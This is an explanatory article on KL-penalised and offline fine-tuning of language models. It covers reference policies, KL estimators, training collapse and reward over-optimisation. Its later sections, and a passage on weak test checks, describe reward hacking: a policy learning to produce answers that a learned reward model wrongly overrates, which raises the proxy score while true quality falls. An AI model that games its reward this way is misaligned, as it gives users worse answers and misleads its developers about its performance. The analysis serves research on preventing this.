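# Offline and KL-regularised fine-tuning of language models: is a reference-policy penalty needed for stability?

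## The training methods, the reference model and four meanings of stability

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its initial, general training on a large body of text. It aims to make the model follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems more reliably, and much of it works by rewarding good answers. A common method also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the start of the rewarded training. This penalty is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

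For several years the reference-policy penalty was nearly standard, but it no longer is. Lambert's lecture on current practice, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the systems whose developers left it out. Other teams report that their training runs fail when they remove it. Whether training needs the penalty to stay stable depends on what "stable" means and where the training answers come from.

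### How a language model learns from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers. The formulas below leave out the prompt.

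*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the sequence from which most later work starts. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to give high probability to answers that hired labellers had written. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the pairs in those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the policy answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updated the policy to increase the score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

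Turning preferences into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when y₁'s reward is higher by 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy can be fitted directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This method is known as DPO.

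In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a short program instead of a trained network. The program compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an answer +1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it does not. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, gives 0.1 for the right format and a further 0.9 for a correct result. Such verified rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but the checks sometimes accept wrong solutions. In *TMAX* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues had a language model inspect 14,601 machine-written tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. It flagged 76.4% of them for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and the team repaired most of these before training.

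Whatever the source of the score, the plainest way to learn from it is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. With R(y) for the reward of an answer and J for the average reward, it follows the gradient

∇J(π) = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ], with y drawn from π.

E is an average, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to change the model's parameters to make y more likely. The reward scales this change and, if negative, reverses it, making y less likely. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the starting point for both DAPO and Magistral, uses the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

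The condition "drawn from π" matters for stability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same update when the answers come from another source. Each bad answer then adds −log π(y), which has no upper limit, to the quantity that training maximises. Training can keep increasing this quantity by pushing the probability of one stored bad answer towards zero, until the parameters degenerate. When the policy writes its own answers, this effect fades because an answer with almost no probability is almost never sampled.

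### Policy, reference policy and sampling policy

This section distinguishes three distributions, all of which appear in GRPO's objective. The policy π is the model being trained. The reference policy π_ref is the frozen model, and the penalty measures how far π has drifted from it. The sampling policy μ is whatever produced the answers in the current batch. In GRPO, it is the "old" policy, a copy of π from a few updates earlier.

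The names papers give μ and π_ref do not help to tell them apart. Le Roux and colleagues call μ a "reference distribution", although their method has no penalty for moving away from it. In the basic outline of DPO, the preference pairs are sampled from π_ref, so μ and π_ref are the same model. Many developers instead reuse public pairs generated by another model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred answers to narrow the gap between π_ref and the unknown μ.

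Researchers have to choose the reference model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the best checkpoint so far as the reference. When they used the original base model instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. Any finding about "the KL penalty" therefore concerns a penalty towards a particular model.

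Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while in online training the policy keeps generating new answers to score and learn from. Offline runs need much less compute but generally improve a model less (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*). Training is "off-policy" whenever μ differs from π, even slightly, so online training is rarely fully on-policy. The DAPO run drew 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and then made 16 updates before sampling again, so every update after the first used answers from a slightly outdated policy. Mistral's system loads new weights while the model is partway through an answer.

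Developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even when the weights are identical. *Beyond Precision* (2026) presents evidence that this mismatch changes during training instead of staying constant, and that lowering the learning rate at the right time limits it.

The standard correction for off-policy answers is to weight each one by the importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y), so an answer that the current policy would give twice as often as the sampling policy counts double. This ratio can become extreme for long answers because it is a product over tokens. A ratio of just 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives about 21,000 for the whole answer. PPO for language models works token by token, and the gain from changing a token's probability stops growing once its ratio passes the edge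 of a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. The band acts as a trust region, a limit on how far one round of updates should move the policy. It limits movement relative to μ, which is itself updated during training, and doesn't involve π_ref, so many small permitted steps can take the policy far from the reference.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so "distance from the reference" has two readings. The reverse form averages over the policy's own answers and the forward form over the reference's:

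Reverse: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Forward: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)]

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and after training the policy gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With natural logarithms,

Reverse KL = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.50) + 2 × 0.01 ln(0.01/0.25) = 0.659 − 0.064 = 0.595

Forward KL = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) = −0.336 + 1.609 = 1.273

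The policy now assigns almost no probability to two answers, and forward KL is more than twice as large as reverse KL. If their probability falls to zero, forward KL becomes infinite while reverse KL reaches only ln 2, about 0.693. If the distributions are swapped, so that the reference is narrow and the policy is spread out, the two KL values swap as well. Reverse KL therefore penalises a policy lightly for dropping answers that the reference had and heavily for adding answers that the reference lacked.

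The usual penalty is reverse KL, because an online algorithm already has samples from the policy. By contrast, Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising a forward KL from the training data to the policy. The two KLs also behaved differently when Huang and colleagues raised the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reverse KL shrank drastically after 100 steps, while forward KL fell much more slowly.

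### Two separate choices

A fine-tuning method can be offline, KL-regularised, both or neither. "Offline" describes the data, while "KL-regularised" describes an anchor to a reference model. The anchor can be an explicit penalty, or it can be built into the loss, which then uses the reference model's probabilities to compare answers. A loss that doesn't use a reference model is called reference-free.

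| | Explicit KL penalty | Reference inside the loss | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Ordinary penalised policy gradient, run on stored answers | DPO: raises preferred answers over rejected ones, relative to the reference's probabilities | SimPO: compares the two answers' average log-probability per token. TOPR: learns from scored answers and fades out bad ones as they become unlikely |
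| **Online** | PPO-style RLHF: subtracts the penalty from a learned reward | AGRO: evens out reward minus scaled drift across fresh answers | DAPO: learns from verified rewards with a clipped importance ratio |

Le Roux and colleagues introduced TOPR, and Tang and colleagues introduced AGRO, which they designed to run in either row of the table. SimPO, a later preference method, trains on preference pairs as DPO does but uses no reference model. Methods in the last column can still restrain the policy. DAPO uses a clipping band and TOPR caps its importance ratios, and both limits are defined relative to μ.

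Separate choices can still interact. Tang and colleagues applied the ordinary penalised gradient to answers from π_ref instead of π, in a toy problem with a known best policy. Training did not converge to that policy, though it did with their own loss. The ordinary gradient failed because its reward term averages over the stored answers while its penalty averages over the current policy's answers, so the two terms balance at a different policy from the best one. A toy problem gives little indication of how large the error would be in a large model, but it does show that a penalty that works online cannot be assumed to have the same effect on a fixed dataset.

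### Four failures that go by the name of instability

In optimisation collapse, training itself breaks down. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an example with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Within the first 60 steps of a DAPO run, accuracy fell to zero, the reward for correct formatting also fell, and the loss and gradient spiked. A second run with the same random seeds did not collapse, so comparing one run with a penalty to one without is weak evidence that the penalty prevents collapse.

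A single token can be enough to start instability. In the reinforcement learning for *LongCat-Next* (2026), a model that handles several kinds of media, the sampling software gave some tokens a probability above 0.4, while the training software gave them about 0.01. Such mismatches coincided with gradient surges. A reference model would not obviously fix this, because the disagreement is between π and μ. Ivison and colleagues, whose runs often collapsed past 300 steps, stabilised them with higher numerical precision in the model's output layer, more answers per prompt and more reliable computing infrastructure, all with β, the weight on the KL penalty, at zero. By contrast, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented it, though this may partly depend on the task.

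During over-optimisation, training reward keeps rising while performance on new problems falls. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, peaked, and then resumed training from that point with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, the score began to drop immediately. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the drop, while a β of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped all progress. The policy had settled on ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to others. A faulty reward model was not the cause, because the reward was verified. With a learned reward, the same failure can also occur because the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.

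A model's answers can lose diversity while its average score is still rising. DAPO reports that in early trials with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell quickly, and the answers to some prompts became nearly identical. This also harms later learning, because GRPO has no differences to learn from when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. The remedy, which involved no reference model, was to raise the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

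Forgetting means the model gets worse at things it could do before. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues on visual navigation, in which the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". The starting model scored 80.8%. It scored 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning on the original version and 91.8% after reinforcement learning. The penalty may also matter within reinforcement learning. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images did better on a mathematical test without the penalty for most of the run, but then declined. It scored lower than the penalised model on general benchmarks throughout.

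Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the others. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT team used the KL penalty specifically against over-optimisation of the reward model. Their models still got worse on public language benchmarks, so they mixed some of the original pretraining back in. Accounts of the penalty tend to group several claims together. Rafailov and colleagues say in a single sentence that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, preserves diversity and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. These are separate empirical claims, and the three-answer example gives some reason to doubt the one about diversity, because the reverse penalty is at most 0.693 when the policy gives up two of the three answers.

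### What the penalty costs

The penalty takes extra memory and computation, which is a reason not to keep it merely as a precaution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts a policy and a reward model as the minimum for RLHF, to which the penalty adds a frozen copy of the policy and PPO adds a fourth network that estimates expected reward. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the frozen copy alone takes about 14 gigabytes. In offline training the answers never change, so the reference can score them once, in advance. In online training it has to process new answers at every step. *Magistral* drops the penalty entirely because Mistral's team judged this overhead unjustified, particularly because their policy moved far from the reference even with the penalty in place.

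The coefficient β also needs tuning, and values tuned for one task transfer poorly to others. Setting β to 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse in the visual-spatial work, but 0.1 did not prevent over-optimisation in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that a KL term can stabilise off-policy training but list slower learning among its drawbacks, and the developers of GLM-5 removed theirs so that reinforcement learning would improve the model faster. The team behind the TMax command-line agents measured the trade-off between stability and reward directly. According to Lambert, a co-author of that work, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

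## What the KL penalty does and how it is computed

A run with a reference-policy penalty maximises the average reward minus a charge for drift:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. At β = 0.1, an extra nat of divergence (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) must add at least 0.1 to the reward to be worthwhile. The objective has an exact solution, which gives the policy that training would reach for a given β if it ran to its end. In practice, software has to estimate the KL term from samples, and some common methods push the model in a different direction from the one the formula implies.

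### The best policy under the penalty

The KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the objective is a single average:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = −β E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*, and leaves a constant behind:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

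J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the identity in this form. Only its last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. DPO starts by rearranging the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

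| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Best policy, β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, the difference multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β). Answer 3's reward is 2 higher than answer 1's, which multiplies its odds against answer 1 by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

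Small changes to β can matter a great deal because it sits inside an exponential. For example, if the verified reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. At β = 0.0001, the value that prevented collapse in the visual-spatial experiments, the multiplier is e to the power of 10,000, and the best policy is almost never wrong. A penalty this weak barely changes the best policy from what it would be with no penalty, so if it prevents collapse, it must do so by changing the updates during training.

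At β = 0 the objective is the average reward alone, and any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal. If there is a single best answer, the optimal policy always gives it. Real runs usually stop well short of the optimum. They also start from the reference model, so that model still affects the result by shaping which answers the policy is likely to try.

Changing the reference during training also changes the solution. Some developers periodically replace π_ref with the current policy, and Zhang measures the KL from the sampling policy μ, which moves during training. If each round reaches its optimum, the exponents add up, so five rounds at β = 1, with the reference reset after each, give the policy in the β = 0.2 row. A moving reference therefore doesn't limit the policy's total distance from the original reference, and neither does a clipping band around μ.

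### Origins and the β controller

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where KL control penalises a controller for departing from a system's default behaviour. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025), *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques et al., 2017) was the first paper to propose it for sequence models. The penalty was meant to preserve what a model had learned from data while reinforcement learning trained it on a separate reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied the penalty to language models with a learned reward.

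Ziegler and colleagues also described a way to avoid choosing β by hand. They picked a target for the KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β rises by up to 2% per update if the policy has drifted too far from the reference, and falls by up to 2% if it has stayed too close. The target KL therefore doesn't depend on the reward's units. Doubling every reward doubles the β needed to reach a given KL, and the best policy stays the same. The developer still has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

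### The penalty as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. Maximising the objective amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, the objective does not depend on the model's starting distribution, and its optimum is degenerate even if the reward is perfect and exploration is unlimited.

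This interpretation separates the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure to reach the chosen target. It also connects fine-tuning with methods that leave the weights unchanged. For example, discarding unacceptable answers and drawing again amounts to sampling from a posterior in which those answers have probability zero.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. As evidence, they say that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Later results count against the first claim, since DAPO and Magistral both improved models with verified rewards and no KL term. The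 optimum without the KL term is provably degenerate, but a finite training run need not get near it.

Calling π* a posterior also assumes that the reward measures evidence on a meaningful scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives some basis for this, because exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a labeller prefers one answer to another. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference's odds by these preference odds. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by the fifth power of the preference odds, as if five independent labellers had supplied the same evidence. Verified rewards have no such basis. DAPO scores answers +1 or −1, which squares the factor that scores of 1 and 0 would give, although the check is the same. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. The exponential also gives a mistaken difference in reward as much weight as a correct one. Korbak and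 colleagues note that a reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences, and that two InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

This analysis also assumes that training reaches π*. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent π*, and a policy cannot learn from good answers that it never samples. When training cannot reach π*, the choice of loss affects which policy the model learns instead. Zhang shows that maximising J finds the available policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*), whereas fitting the log-probabilities of π* by least squares can produce a different one. The solution also doesn't explain how the policy changes during training. Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not yet explain Bai and colleagues' finding that reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL throughout RLHF training.

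### Three estimates of the KL

Reaching π* also requires that each update follow the gradient of J, which means estimating a KL divergence over all possible answers. There are far too many to enumerate, so developers sample answers from the policy and compute an estimate from each. Three formulas are in common use, known as k1, k2 and k3 after a 2020 note by John Schulman. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y),

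k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The table applies them to the example, with the β = 1 solution as the current policy. The true reverse KL is 0.30.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| k2 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| k3 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

k1 is just the logarithm inside the definition of KL. Its average is right, but single values can be negative and vary widely. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero because the reference's probabilities sum to 1. The average therefore stays correct, no single value is negative, and the values vary less when the two policies are close. k2 also varies less than k1, but its average is slightly off.

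Of the three formulas, k3 looks like the best for measuring the KL divergence, and GRPO uses it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that measurement quality is the wrong test. Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the formula's average is right.

### Subtracting it from the reward or adding it to the loss

PPO-style RLHF subtracts β·k1 from the reward and treats the result as an ordinary score. GRPO adds β·k3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and lets the software differentiate it. The two placements produce different gradients because the average of an estimate k depends on the policy in two ways:

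∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

The first term accounts for the change in each answer's estimate, and the second for the change in how often the policy gives each answer. Differentiating an estimate on sampled answers produces only the first term, and putting the estimate in the reward produces only the second.

For the reverse KL itself, the full gradient is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

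Its other term vanishes because E[∇log π(y)] is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1. The same fact makes it easy to work out what happens when software differentiates each formula as a loss on fresh samples:

k1: ∇k1 = ∇log π(y), which averages to zero.

k2: ∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y), which averages to the gradient of the reverse KL.

k3: ∇k3 = (1 − w) ∇log π(y), which averages to −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the forward KL.

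Using k1 as a loss does not restrain the policy, because its gradient doesn't contain the reference model. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but it has the right gradient when used as a loss, and Liu and colleagues prove that this matches putting k1 in the reward. GRPO's objective is written with the reverse KL, but its loss has the gradient of the forward KL.

In the example, the numbers for each choice are the changes to the three answers' logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) in the direction that reduces the penalty.

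| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | +0.30 | +0.02 | −0.32 |
| k3 as a loss | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.03 | +0.10 | −0.08 |

The updates in the top two rows both move the policy back towards the reference, although they differ on answer 2. Putting k3 in the reward instead lowers the probability of answer 1 further, even though the policy has already cut it from 0.60 to 0.28. k3 is large whenever the policy and reference probabilities differ, in either direction, so subtracting it from the reward discourages answers that the policy has already made much less likely than they are under the reference. Making them even less likely raises k3 again. The resulting gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL.

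### When the estimator causes the instability

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these configurations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used newly sampled answers, so stale data did not confound the results.

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β in both models. With k1 as a loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at least one lower value. Where Qwen remained stable, it performed much as it did with no penalty, as expected from the zero average. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss.

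A further experiment is good evidence that the wrong gradient was the cause. Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss of a Qwen run at β = 0.1, which supplies both terms of the gradient. This version beat k3 as a loss and did best of all on subjects outside mathematics, although the same formula had caused a collapse when it was in the reward alone. A report that "the KL penalty" destabilised training is therefore weak evidence about penalties in general unless it also gives the formula and its placement.

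Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 as a loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over k3 for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gap to the biased gradient of k3, but the configurations also differ in other ways. k1 in the reward uses the reverse KL instead of the forward one and accounts for later tokens as well as the current one, and the same β need not restrain the policy equally in both. Shah and colleagues did not include a run with k2 as a loss, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

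Raising β lowered the scores in both stable configurations. These experiments are good evidence about how to implement a penalty, but they give little reason to think that short runs on fresh answers need one.

Liu and colleagues saw no such instability when they used k1 as a loss. In their GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, its training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. Using k2 or k3 as a loss gave lower rewards than using no penalty, but k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and its rewards and answer lengths fluctuated less.

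Noise may explain the difference over k1. A term that averages to zero over all answers is rarely zero in a batch, and a larger β amplifies the error. How much noise a run can tolerate probably depends on the model and the batch.

Using k1 as a loss is more dangerous when answers are reused. When Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older policy μ, and the average of ∇log π(y) over them is no longer zero. It equals −∇KL(μ‖π), so minimising the loss pushes the policy away from μ, and the push grows stronger as the gap widens.

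The same mechanism would explain a result in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies language models that fill in text gradually rather than left to right. With k1 as a loss, the estimated KL fell sharply below zero and the gradients exploded, while k2 remained smooth throughout. A true KL can't be negative, so a strongly negative estimate during training is a warning that something is wrong.

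### Whole answers or single tokens

The derivations so far treat an answer as a single choice, as Liu and colleagues do in their proof. Most code instead applies k2 or k3 to each token and adds up the results. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that some implementations of this kind compute only part of the gradient. With ρ_t for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) at token t, the two versions of the reverse-KL gradient are

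Whole answer: E[ Σ_t (ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T) ∇log π(y_t) ]

Token by token: E[ Σ_t ρ_t ∇log π(y_t) ]

The whole-answer version penalises each token for all the drift that follows it. This is correct for J, because an early token can lead to text on which the two models disagree. The token-by-token version ignores that effect but has far fewer terms that add noise, which matters more as answers get longer.

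Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the token-by-token version for long reasoning and for agents, even though it departs from J. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven test sets, while WARP, an earlier method with a whole-answer penalty, averaged 10.6%. WARP also differs from GRPO in other ways, such as merging separately trained models, so this is weak evidence about the penalty alone. Still, it suggests caution about applying the results of Shah and colleagues to agents that work through many steps, because their on-policy runs capped answers at 1,024 tokens.

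The KL can be estimated more exactly for each token, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, since modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 entries. Zhang and Ba compute the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample. They also replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's past weights, which raised GRPO's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding the more exact estimate raised it to 36.4% with reverse KL and 42.3% with forward KL. When they added a term that spreads probability away from the most likely tokens, the reverse KL score rose to 42.5%.

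These results are in tension with the advice to prefer an unbiased reverse-KL gradient, because forward KL, which GRPO follows by accident, did better here once the estimate was less noisy. Which direction works better appears to depend on the task and on what else keeps the policy's choices diverse.

Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights. But a strong penalty can cause instability too, even with a perfect estimate. Their analysis implies that with a fixed reference, the product of the learning rate, β and the largest local curvature of the KL must stay below 2. Above that, each correction carries the policy past the reference and leaves it further away than before.

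### Answers from an older policy

When GRPO reuses a batch for several updates, the importance ratio π/μ in its reward term corrects for the outdated answers, but the KL term has no such correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified this omission in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* and proposed multiplying k3 by the same ratio. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem in PPO, because the ratio multiplies the whole reward signal, including the KL penalty.

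DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose researchers introduced GRPO, made this correction for the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The new penalty for each token is

(π/μ) × (w − 1 − log w)

The added factor does two jobs. It reweights the old answers to match the current policy, and it changes the gradient. Differentiating the product gives

(π/μ) × [k3 + (1 − w)] ∇log π = (π/μ) × log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

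The terms in w cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient for that token. This holds even on the first update, when the ratio π/μ equals 1, because the ratio's derivative is not zero. Zhang and Ba explain that if software treats the ratio as a constant, it corrects for the old samples but keeps the forward-KL gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, which uses k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient.

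DeepSeek's stated reason for the change was instability when the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does. In the worked example, suppose the current policy is the β = 0.2 solution and the stored answers come from the β = 1 solution. Answer 1 makes up 28% of the stored batch, but the policy now gives it a probability of only 0.0003. The old k3 loss multiplies ∇log π for that answer by about −2,247, which pushes the policy to make it likely again. The corrected version multiplies it by about −0.007.

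On fresh samples the push would be just as large, but it would be rare because answer 1 would be drawn only about once in 3,700 samples, whereas with stale data it is constant. This sensitivity might also help explain how a β as small as 0.0001 can affect a GRPO run at all, although nobody seems to have tested that.

k3 as a loss has the opposite weakness for answers that the policy has come to favour. Its multiplier can never exceed 1, however far the policy's probability rises above the reference's, while the multiplier for the reverse KL keeps growing. Liu and colleagues expect this to weaken the restraint late in training, when the policy has moved furthest.

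It is hard to tell how much the correction contributed to DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek describes it alongside three other stabilising measures, one of which discards bad answers that have become too unlikely under the current policy. DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

The results of Zhang, Liu and colleagues have the same limitation. One of their methods reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for DAPO and 41% for GRPO at their best checkpoints. Those runs combined a corrected KL term with different clipping and regular updates to the reference, so the gain cannot be attributed to the correction alone.

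Shah and colleagues tested more cleanly whether stale data makes a penalty necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with a system that let the sampling policy fall about ten steps behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 as a loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, at a β of only 0.005. None of these four configurations gives the exact gradient of J in this setting, so exactness doesn't explain why two of them worked. Those two both pull the policy towards the reference, and a roughly correct pull was enough in these runs.

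## Whether the penalty stops a model from exploiting a learned reward

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically includes a reference-policy penalty because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned reward is accurate on the kind of answers that the reference model gives, because developers trained the reward model on such answers.
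2. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.
3. So the policy stays where the reward is accurate, and a higher learned reward means better answers.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a small KL divergence implies a small error in the average reward. But KL doesn't depend on whether the reward model misjudges the answers that gained probability.

A small example shows how the argument can succeed or fail. Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.80, a good answer with probability 0.199 and an exploit, which the reward model badly overrates, with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, while their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The formula for the best policy under the penalty then gives these results:

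| | Probability of the exploit | Average learned reward | Average true value | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 3.07 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | −0.98 | 6.81 |

The reward model is right about 999 in every 1,000 of the reference policy's answers, yet the policy trained at β = 0.1 produces the exploit almost every time. A β of 0.4 works well, but a developer who sees only the learned reward cannot tell that it is the better choice.

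### Gold and proxy rewards

Testing the argument requires a measure of true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then trained policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

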